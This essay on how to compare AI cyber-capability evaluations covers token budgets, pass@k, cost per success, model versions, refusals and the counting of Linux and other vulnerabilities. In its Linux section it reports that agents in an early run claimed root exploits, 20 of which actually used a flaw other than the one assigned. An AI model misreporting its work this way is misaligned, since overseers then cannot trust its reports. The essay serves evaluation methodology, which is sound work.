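AISI's follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, covers software engineering, mathematics and medicine as well as security. It expresses some of the cyber results as an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. If one developer tested that model with the smaller budget and another with the larger, the second could appear to have a model six times as capable.

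Over the past year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months, although the two figures cover different periods and the conversion is only a guide. A small budget therefore tends to understate a new model's lead over an old one. It could also favour a developer whose latest release is a year old over a rival with a newer model.

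This is probably because long tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose with the time a person would take to do it. No model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the newest models have the most to gain on those tasks.

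It is less certain how steeply the need for tokens rises with task length. AISI reports that tokens grow with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so an hour-long task should need at most about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But it also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task millions, which suggests a ratio closer to a thousand. Until the full analysis is published, the formula is a poor basis for setting a budget.

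The longest horizons are also harder to estimate. At the frontier, AISI puts the horizon at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. But AISI defended its smaller cap by writing that without it, success rates are so high that horizons "become impossible to calculate". If models solve nearly everything in the suite, a 14-hour estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve and the few long tasks that remain unsolved. It is well supported that a larger token budget lengthens the horizon, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

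### When more budget doesn't help

An agent that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymised model hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit hardly improved its score, apparently because the model was using tokens without getting closer to a solution. PatchBench also found that a larger budget barely helped with patching.

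The benefit of extra tokens also varies by field. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the largest typical budget for SWE-Bench Pro, from 16 million tokens to 30 million, which raised scores by an average of 0.3 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works. An agent investigating security logs gets no error message when it misses the crucial entry, and in *Beyond Success Rate*, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap on such investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

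Testers can check whether a budget was large enough by measuring the slope at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues use this formula:

```
slope at the cap = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log10(2)
```

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth counts as weak if the slope is below 1. For example, a model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 61% at 50 million has a slope of 3.3, so it is still improving. All ten models that AISI ran on the 71 cyber puzzles had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens. Their scores at that budget are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do, even though the budget was 20 times AISI's usual cap.

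### One attempt or sixteen

A tester can also spend the budget on more attempts. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is therefore:

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task per attempt has a 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The table applies this formula to four of the tests on Epoch AI's list, assuming the same 10% chance for every task.

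| Test | Published measure | Score at 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, public leaderboard | pass@1 | 10% |
| Anthropic's smart-contract test | pass@8 | 57% |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles | pass@12 | 72% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | pass@16 | 81% |

These tests contain different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. A reader who sees 81% in one system card and 10% in another may also not realise that a difference in the number of attempts could explain the gap by itself.

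The formula can convert a published pass@16 into a pass@1 only if every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 10%, because repeated attempts don't help on the tasks it never solves. A published pass@16 of 81% is compatible with a pass@1 anywhere from about 10% to 81%. To convert the score, readers need the number of successes on each task.

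The way attempts are counted can also change the score. OpenAI runs each capture-the-flag puzzle 16 times and reports pass@12. The standard estimate of pass@12 is the probability that 12 attempts drawn at random from the 16 include at least one success. A puzzle solved once in 16 attempts then counts as 75% solved, though its pass@1 is about 6%. OpenAI's description, which Epoch AI quotes, refers to "the best set of rollouts", and it's unclear whether that means the standard estimate or something more generous.

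Pass@k is a reasonable measure of risk when an attacker can try again freely and can tell when an attempt has worked. It overstates the usefulness of a tool whose users have to check every answer by hand, because it doesn't count the time spent on failed attempts.

### One long run or several short ones

Sixteen attempts of 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 160 million. A fair comparison should therefore match the total budget as well as the budget per attempt. Testers also have to decide how to divide the total. They can spend it serially, in one long run, or in parallel, across several independent runs.

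McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones by splitting a fixed number of tokens equally between one, two, five or ten runs. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, one run of 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of tasks on average, while ten runs of 1 million tokens together solved 72.0%. Splitting the budget helped only once the total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, because very short runs ended before the agents could make progress. The newest models generally gained least from the split, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

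The team did not include the cyber tasks in this analysis, and TerminalBench is only a rough guide to them. The result can reverse when a task takes a large minimum number of tokens to finish. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed to finish, while a single run of 100 million had a chance.

There is also evidence against very long runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs by coding agents in programming contests with the best of several independent attempts. After the first few compactions, continuing a run improved results no faster than starting again, and often more slowly. Contest programs earn graded scores, so keeping the best of many decent answers helps more there than in an exploit test with one secret to find. Still, a developer that reports only long runs may understate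 what its model could do with a few fresh starts.

The number of answers an agent may submit in one run is a third choice. *Beyond Success Rate* allowed three on Cybench. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999, ending a run early if the agent kept repeating itself. They counted a run as successful if any answer was right, even when the agent had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. With only the first counted, success was 10.4 points lower on TerminalBench and 14.4 lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In exploit tests, the agent can often see immediately whether it has succeeded, so allowing many submissions is realistic, but both developers should allow the same number.

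### Cost per success

Irregular defines cost per success as the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c/p.

A low success rate can mislead. A leading model solved one of Irregular's cryptography challenges in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. The second challenge has the higher success rate but costs more than four times as much to solve.

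Failed attempts account for most of the expense. A successful attempt at the network challenge cost only $7.15, because the agent stopped when it reached its goal. A developer that published the average cost of successful attempts alone would make its model look over a hundred times cheaper than if it also counted the failures.

The cap on each attempt also affects the result. In another invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of hard tasks. Five succeed after $2 of spending, another 20 after $5 and another five after $20. The remaining 70 would never succeed.

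| Cap per attempt | Total spent | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $200 | 5 | $40 |
| $5 | $485 | 25 | $19 |
| $20 | $1,610 | 30 | $54 |
| $50 | $3,710 | 30 | $124 |

A very low cap wastes money on many attempts that stop just short of success, while a very high cap wastes it on long, hopeless ones. Cost is lowest in between, here at a cap of $5. AISI and Irregular also found in their data that cost falls and then rises as the cap increases. To compare two models fairly on cost, a tester should find the lowest-cost cap for each, since the same cap could suit one model much better than the other.

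AISI suggests that testers can use the minimum to choose a budget that will "maximise capability estimation without overspending". I don't think it can do both. In the example, the minimum is at a $5 cap, which misses five of the 30 successes. If those five were the only solutions to the hardest tasks, a safety tester who stopped there would report those tasks as unsolved. The minimum is a good budget for a buyer, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities should keep raising the budget until new successes stop.

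Cost per success is undefined when an agent never succeeds, but the money spent still gives a rough lower bound. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n (at 95% confidence), so the cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. After $9,000 of failed attempts, a success would likely cost over $3,000. After only $2, the bound is about $0.67, which tells a tester almost nothing.

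Irregular also warns that the measure suits some threats better than others. It fits criminals who attack many targets and lose little when an attempt fails. A spy who gets one chance before the target notices cares far more about the success rate on the first attempt.

### Publishing curves, and paying for them

Developers should publish curves of capability against budget, so that readers can compare models at any budget both curves cover. If one model leads throughout that range, in both tokens and money, the ranking doesn't depend on the budget. If the curves cross, developers should report where. A single score is enough only where the curve has flattened.

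Published results often leave out the limits needed to make budgets equal. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, including papers, system cards and leaderboards, for the limits used on the benchmarks in their study. They found that 69% gave no token limit, 56% didn't say how many independent attempts each task received, and 93% gave no cap on cost. Most of the benchmarks were not cyber tests, but missing information would be just as damaging in a cyber test.

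The main objection is expense. AISI concedes that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", a warning that MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported in July. The cost depends on the model and the task. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost $3,550 per model, which is trivial for a developer and affordable for many universities. The same number of attempts would cost over $72,000 at $204 each, the average for Mythos Preview in ExploitBench's plain harness.

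A tester can produce the whole curve from one set of runs by letting every attempt run up to the highest cap and recording when each success occurs. A success at 12 million tokens counts as a failure under a 10-million cap and a success under a 20-million one. *Beyond Success Rate* used this method for its $0.80 comparison.

The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap. METR points out that an agent that knows its budget may plan differently, as a person would with a day instead of a week, but says the size of this effect is unclear. The engineering study offers a little evidence that it is small. Agents that saw a running count of their remaining tokens passed 12 of 16 attempts, and agents that didn't passed 14 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Testers could check the assumption by running a few tasks separately at the lower cap.

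For models that are expensive to run, a tester could run every task at a moderate budget, then rerun a random sample of the unsolved tasks at a much larger budget. If the sample yields no new successes, the moderate budget was probably enough. If it yields several, the published score should be labelled a lower bound. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs. This would save the most money, but a success rate that rises in a straight line on a logarithmic chart has to level off before it reaches 100%, and those runs may not show where.

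A low fixed cap is still useful. AISI's 2.5-million-token limit keeps an easy set of tasks hard enough to separate the best models and lets AISI compare new results with old ones. Two developers could agree to publish their scores at that cap alongside the full curves. The low-budget score would show what their models can do with few tokens, while the high-budget end of the curves would come closer to what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

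## Which version of the model was tested, and did it refuse?

One product name may cover several models that differ in ability and in which tasks they refuse, so two developers who match their tools and budgets can still compare the wrong models. Unless the tester records refusals separately, a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that attempts it and fails.

### One name, several models

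The same model name can refer to at least five different test subjects. An early checkpoint is a copy of the model saved before training has finished. The released model is the one customers get, with its safeguards on. The developer may keep another version with safeguards off for testing, and may train a cyber variant for security work. A service may also send requests to a second model when its main model refuses them, in which case the score measures the two models together.

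A dispute about Claude Mythos Preview arose partly because the two sides were discussing different versions of the model. Anthropic had presented it as a leap in cyber skills, and sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early checkpoint, but the version Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's participants on 7 April was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

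Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index and measured how far each model was ahead of the trend since early 2025. The April version was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The size of the lead is uncertain, but other results also put the April version ahead. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while the other models never did.

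The mix-up explains only part of the dispute. Many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version were close to saturated, meaning top scores were too near the achievable maximum to separate the models. Even the right version would have looked only slightly better on those tests.

A developer can also change a model after announcing it without changing its name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.8% on CyberGym as a preview and 85.6% after an update, according to CyberMaterial. The 83.1% reported for Mythos Preview lies between the two, so whether GPT-5.5-Cyber ranks above or below it depends on which version a chart shows. Gaps this small could also come from the set-up or from chance. Neowin's headline, *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, ranked the updated version above a newer Anthropic model, when only about 30 partner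 organisations could use it.

### Filters and trained refusals

Safeguards combine filters with trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two access tiers that deal with these separately. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trained for security work, partly so that they refuse less.

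OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced security requests, such as requests to develop a chain of exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point. A model can run without filters and still refuse 98% of the requests, so "safeguards off" is too vague a description of a test. But OpenAI chose these requests for their high risk, and Sol would probably refuse ordinary defensive work far less often.

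The completion rate measures how often a model complies with requests, and a model that complies more often isn't always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly 50 times as many of these requests as Sol did under Daybreak Blue, yet Sol did better on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on an internal test of finding flaws and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model's shorter reports. The cyber model did better on ExploitGym and on a test of finding severe new flaws. It also tends to use more tokens, so even a comparison between two versions from one developer can mix differences in training and budget.

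Refusal rates and capability scores may also come from different settings of the same model. In a document on its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most usage happens there, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but a reader can't combine the two results to work out how often the model would complete a dangerous task.

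### RemoteExploitBench

In November 2026 OpenAI published a comparison in which one model's score was due entirely to refusals. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran both models on RemoteExploitBench, whose targets include the code-hosting system GitLab and the PostgreSQL database, as Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

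Astra's 0% is no evidence that the extra training created the ability from nothing, though a reader who saw 95% beside 0% on a chart could easily conclude that. GPT-6 Cyber scored 95% and failed only one task, so the test probably has about 20. If Astra had tried 20 tasks and failed them all, its true success rate would probably be below 15%, by the 3/n rule for repeated failures. Because Astra refused the tasks instead, its score sets no upper limit on its true success rate.

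The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run.

The RemoteExploitBench result is still useful to a security team choosing between tiers, because it shows that the team would get no help from Astra on tasks like these with Daybreak Blue, however capable the model is.

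Refusals could matter just as much where the gap is small. In a test of finding flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%. If Astra had refused a fifth of the test and the grader had counted the refused part as missed, Astra would have found about 40% of the flaws in the part it attempted. Refusals could then explain nearly the whole gap. Readers need the number of refusals to rule this out.

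### The same refusals, scored three ways

Suppose models A and B are given the same 100 tasks. Model A refuses 40, attempts the other 60 and solves 42. Model B refuses none and solves 62, of which A attempted 48 and refused 14.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 42 of 100 = 42% | 62 of 100 = 62% | B by 20 |
| Drop refused tasks from the refusing model's score only | 42 of 60 = 70% | 62 of 100 = 62% | A by 8 |
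| Score both models on the tasks that both attempted | 42 of 60 = 70% | 48 of 60 = 80% | B by 10 |

Counting refusals as failures mixes a model's willingness with its ability. Dropping the refused tasks from Model A's score alone puts A ahead of Model B, but only because A is then scored on easier tasks. B solved 80% of the tasks that A attempted and 35% of the ones A refused, so the refused tasks were much harder. This could happen often, since a request for a full exploit is both more likely to be refused and harder to fulfil than a request to explain a crash.

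Scoring both models on the 60 shared tasks is fair, but the result covers only the milder part of the test. For A's ability on all 100 tasks, the results give only a range:

```
lowest possible score  = solved / all tasks             = 42 / 100        = 42%
highest possible score = (solved + refused) / all tasks = (42 + 40) / 100 = 82%
```

Model B's 62% falls in the middle of that range, so these results can't show which model is more capable. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. For Astra on RemoteExploitBench, it runs from 0% to 100%.

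OpenAI also makes the broader claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, "even when Astra does not refuse the request" (quoted from the announcement, via CyberScoop, in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). This is good evidence of greater ability if OpenAI compared the two on tasks that both models attempted. It is harder to interpret if each model's average covers a different set of tasks. Either way, the comparison doesn't show how Astra would have done on the tasks it refused.

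A service that passes refused requests to another model needs its own label. If A's developer sent the 40 refused tasks to an older model that solved 10 of them, the service would score 52%. A customer would want to know that figure, but publishing it as model A's score would be wrong.

Even counting refusals takes some judgement, because an agent may work on a task for an hour and then decline the last step, or refuse on one attempt and agree on the next. Testers should record refusals for every attempt and note how far the agent had got. Some refusals may also be hard to recognise. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "safely completing unsafe requests", which can mean helping with only the harmless part. If an agent explains how to fix a flaw but leaves out the exploit, it hasn't refused outright, yet an exploit test would record a plain failure.

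### Who can test the least restricted versions

A developer can run its own model with safeguards off, but it usually can't do the same with a rival's. OpenAI checks people's identity before admitting them to either Daybreak tier, monitors them, and restricts what they may use the models for. It released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers within Daybreak Red. A competitor would need OpenAI's approval to benchmark the model, and OpenAI has little commercial reason to give it.

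The restrictions are useful because a model that helps with any exploit would also help criminals, but they also get in the way of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across frontier models. Some researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA.

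Unequal access can bias a comparison even when the tester is honest. Suppose two rival models would each solve 60% of the tasks in a test with safeguards off. The first developer tests its own model that way and gets 60%, but it tests the rival's public version, which refuses 30% of the tasks. If the refused tasks are as hard as the rest, the rival scores 42%, and the 18-point gap is due to refusals rather than a difference in capability.

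Outside evaluators can sometimes get fuller access, but only if the developer cooperates. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and says the depth of the evaluation reflects that commitment. The AI Security Institute compared three OpenAI models on its hardest network and expects to test other developers' models later. An evaluator can compare one company's models with each other, but it can't rank two companies until it has equivalent versions from both.

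### Which version suits which question

| Question | Version to test | What to do with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most this model could do? | Safeguards off, plus any cyber-tuned variant | Treat the task as untested and report a range |
| What can an ordinary customer get from it? | The deployed version, safeguards on | Count them as failures |
| Which service should a security team buy? | The tier that the team can get | Count them as failures |
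| Is the new model more capable than the last one? | The same kind of version of each | Report them separately |

A model's maximum ability matters to a government because safeguards can fail, someone could steal the model, and the developer might later release a less restricted variant. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra concerns this kind of ability. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) explains that the rating describes what Astra can do "given the appropriate tools and access". The rating can be correct even if a customer finds that Astra refuses every exploit task.

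To estimate maximum capability, a developer should test both the general model without safeguards and the cyber variant, since GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than Sol on some tests and lower on others. Testers should also report how many tasks the model refused with the safeguards off. If it still refused a third of them, its score is only a lower bound on its capability.

Tests of the deployed version have a different weakness in that they go out of date quickly. OpenAI refined GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards after the security company Dragos tested it in a mock power plant, and such a change can alter what users get even if the underlying model stays the same. A score for a deployed model should therefore come with the model's name, the access tier, the date of the test and a warning that the benchmark asked for each task in one particular way. A capability benchmark isn't designed to measure how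 well the safeguards withstand someone determined to misuse the model.

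## How can counts of newly found vulnerabilities be compared?

Unlike a benchmark, which scores a model against a fixed list of tasks, a search of real software has no known total to measure against. If a developer announces that its model found 500 flaws in a program, the program could have had 510 flaws or 50,000.

### Why real code has no answer key

Two ratios describe how well a search went:

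```
precision = real flaws reported / all flaws reported
recall    = real flaws reported / all real flaws in the code
```

Suppose model A reports 100 flaws in a program, of which 40 are real, and model B reports 50, of which 45 are real. B found more real flaws and wasted less of the programmers' time, even though A reported more. Checking all 150 reports gives each model's precision (the share of its reports that are real), which is 40% for A and 90% for B. It can't give recall (the share of the program's real flaws that a model found), because that total includes flaws no one has found. B's recall would be 75% if the program had 60 real flaws and 1% if it had 4,500.

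Suppose model A finds 40 vulnerabilities and model B finds 45. If both searched the same code, B's recall (the share of existing vulnerabilities it found) is 45/40 of A's, however many the code contains. If they searched different programs, A may have found a larger share despite its lower count. The first thing to match is therefore the target, down to the version of the code.

### OpenAI's Linux run, stage by stage

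In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an automated pipeline of AI agents on the latest Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and much of the cloud. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, reports 948 local privilege escalation flaws. Each one lets someone with an ordinary account become root, the user with full control of the machine. These flaws don't let an attacker in from the internet.

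A headline could have used several other numbers from the run. Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026), a Polish news report, gives the cost of most stages in API credits, which customers use to pay for a model. The last column below is the total spent up to each stage divided by the number of items left.

| Stage | What was left | Cost of stage | Spending so far per item |
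|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to look | 5,034 targets, about 7% of the kernel's code | $3,426 | |
| Read the code | 2,308 candidate flaws | $316,549 | $139 |
| Reproduce each flaw | 1,724 reproduced | $73,330 | $228 |
| Write exploits | 1,169 working root exploits | $775,929 | $1,000 |
| Group exploits, write patches | 948 distinct flaws | about $44,000 (the remainder) | $1,280 |

A developer could report that the same run cost $139 per Linux flaw if it counted candidates, or $1,280 if it counted only distinct flaws with working exploits.

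To reproduce a flaw, an agent wrote a proof of concept and ran it in an isolated virtual machine, on a kernel built with a sanitizer. It revised the proof of concept until it triggered the flaw or the attempt ended. The agent reproduced about 75% of the candidates. According to OpenAI, 3.1% of the 584 failures, or about 18, came from misreading the code. Others needed privileges that an ordinary user lacks, or conditions too hard to set up in the time available. The precision of the candidate list is therefore between about 75% and 99%, depending on whether flaws that were never triggered count as real.

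OpenAI then selected 1,238 candidates for root exploits and 313 for information leaks, and other agents attacked machines with the standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 root exploits and 291 proofs of concept for leaks. Merging root exploits that used the same flaw removed 221 of them, or 19%, even though OpenAI had already removed duplicates from the candidates. If the same share of the 1,724 reproduced findings are repeats, they come to about 1,400 distinct flaws, though that is a guess.

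Mixing numbers from before and after the merging leads to errors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, describes 1,724 flaws, of which the system exploited 948. The agents produced root exploits for 94% of the candidates selected for them, but a reader who divided 948 by 1,724 would get a success rate of 55%.

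The agents' own reports also needed checking. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* recounts. The 20 exploits worked, but they were not evidence about the assigned flaws. If another agent had already exploited the flaw one of them used, the list would count that flaw twice. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

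The pipeline also wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. These patches are proposals for the kernel's maintainers to consider, so 948 is not the number of flaws fixed. Some early patches blocked the PoC but changed more code than necessary, risked slowing the kernel or ignored the project's conventions. OpenAI now prompts the model to run automatic checks on its patch, follow the practices of nearby code and look for variants of the flaw, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

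OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the maintainers, but the $1.21 million covers only API credits, not their wages. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls its costs an upper bound because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. That forecast is about later runs, so finding and confirming one of these flaws may still have cost more than $1,280.

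### How many of the flaws were new?

The scan and the manual analysis took ten days. By the end, the maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws and had patches pending for another 43, and people were publicly discussing 299 more. If these groups don't overlap, others knew about 403 of the flaws, or 43%, and the public didn't know about the other 545.

Either number is defensible if the developer explains it. The 948 are the better measure of the pipeline's ability because it found them all from the code, as long as the agents couldn't look up the public discussions. The 545 are closer to what the run added to Linux's security. A developer that published within a day of its scan would also count more new flaws than one that spent ten days checking, because other people keep finding flaws in the meantime.

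### Different targets and different units

OpenAI also ran the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for attacks on a hardened kernel with fewer parts exposed. That campaign produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The main run, on the ordinary kernel, cost 37 times as much and found 948 distinct flaws, at a similar cost of about $1,280 each. The difference between the totals mostly reflects how much code was exposed and how much OpenAI spent.

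The unit counted can affect the total as much as the target searched. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team's search of the Linux kernel with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fuzzer, which produced around 200 unique crashes. Just over 20 of the bugs had CVE numbers, the public identifiers for recorded vulnerabilities, and the team was still disclosing the rest. The same work could therefore be reported as 200 or 20. Neither number should be compared with OpenAI's 948, because a crash may never give an attacker root access.

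The team also reports how much human help went into its best-known exploit, which won a $10,000 kernelCTF reward. The agent spent two days failing to get past one obstacle before a human expert found a way around it using an unrelated part of the kernel. If such an exploit is counted as the model's, the count needs a note about the expert's help.

Two published Firefox figures aren't comparable because one counts successful attempts to exploit known flaws and the other counts newly found flaws. In Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, the model developed working exploits from flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine 181 times, against two for Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Mythos Preview's task was to exploit them. Several of the 181 successful attempts may have used the same flaw. Help Net Security has reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found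 81 Firefox flaws that earlier AI testing missed.

OpenAI converts its own count into a dollar value. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux root exploit, and at those prices the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. OpenAI acknowledges that the conversion is hypothetical. Those prices are for something rare, and they would surely collapse if 948 exploits went on sale at once.

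### One developer's two runs, and another developer's total

OpenAI reports that the new model found more than five times as many root flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July. The July run produced 166 exploits at a cost of $513,690, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. Comparing the two runs is much fairer than most such comparisons because one developer searched the same project for the same type of flaw both times, although the budgets differed.

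| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | New model, October | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root exploits (October: distinct flaws) | 166 | 948 | 5.7 |
| API cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 | 2.4 |
| Cost per exploit | $3,095 | $1,280 | 0.41 |

If Sol's count had risen in proportion to spending, it would have found 392 flaws with October's budget. It would probably have found fewer, because the easy flaws are found first. Its total on that budget should therefore lie between 166 and 392, which means the new model would find 2.4 to 5.7 times as many flaws as Sol at equal spending.

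Other differences could put the true figure outside that range. The kernel had three more months of repairs before the October run, which made finding vulnerabilities harder for the new model. But any improvements OpenAI made to the pipeline between July and October would have favoured the new model, as would any refusals by Sol, which turned down nearly all of OpenAI's most advanced security requests even with the filters off. These differences don't cast doubt on the new model's lead, but "five times as many" overstates the difference between the models.

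TechRadar mentions an earlier figure of 24 root exploits for GPT-5.5-Cyber. From 24 to 166 to 948 is a roughly forty-fold increase in under six months, but without the cost of the first run, we can't tell how much of it came from OpenAI spending more.

A comparison with another company's total is much weaker. Anthropic has reported more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source projects, a figure that *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence of how far AI discovery has come. Anthropic counted flaws across many programs by severity rating, while OpenAI counted flaws in one kernel that had a working exploit. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has scanned 3,915 projects with its own automated system. It may have picked up a few easy flaws in each project, whereas OpenAI found hundreds of harder ones in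 a single project, so ranking the three organisations by their totals would be meaningless.

### Project Glasswing and the cost of looking

The same problem affects the best-known evidence that Mythos Preview is a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing.

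Epoch AI argues that the rise may come from the extra spending, since companies that search much harder will find more flaws with almost any competent tool. A count of 362 against a baseline of 100 could come from a model that finds 3.6 times as much per dollar, or from an unchanged model with 3.6 times the budget. Vulnerability disclosures also rose across the industry, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers reported by Enter.co.

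The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer library, reported one of the few results from code that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, issues than earlier tools had.

Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but people have audited curl so heavily that there may have been little left for even a far better model to find. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't find serious flaws in every project it searches, but weaker evidence that older models would have matched it on other projects.

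Several Glasswing partners were more impressed. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers valued the low number of false alarms. But most of these statements compare the model with people or make no comparison. Amazon's cloud business said that Mythos Preview was better than previous models, but gave no numbers to show how much better.

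In principle, a company could easily test the spending explanation by running an older model over the same version of its code, with the same budget, and counting how many of the new model's finds come up again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* contains a small example. GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws found in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Irregular didn't treat them as evidence of a new level of ability.

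### Echo's test of three models in one harness

In November 2026 Echo, a software security company, ran three models from different developers on the same code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, each searched three open-source packages for vulnerabilities in Echo's harness, with the same validation process for all three models.

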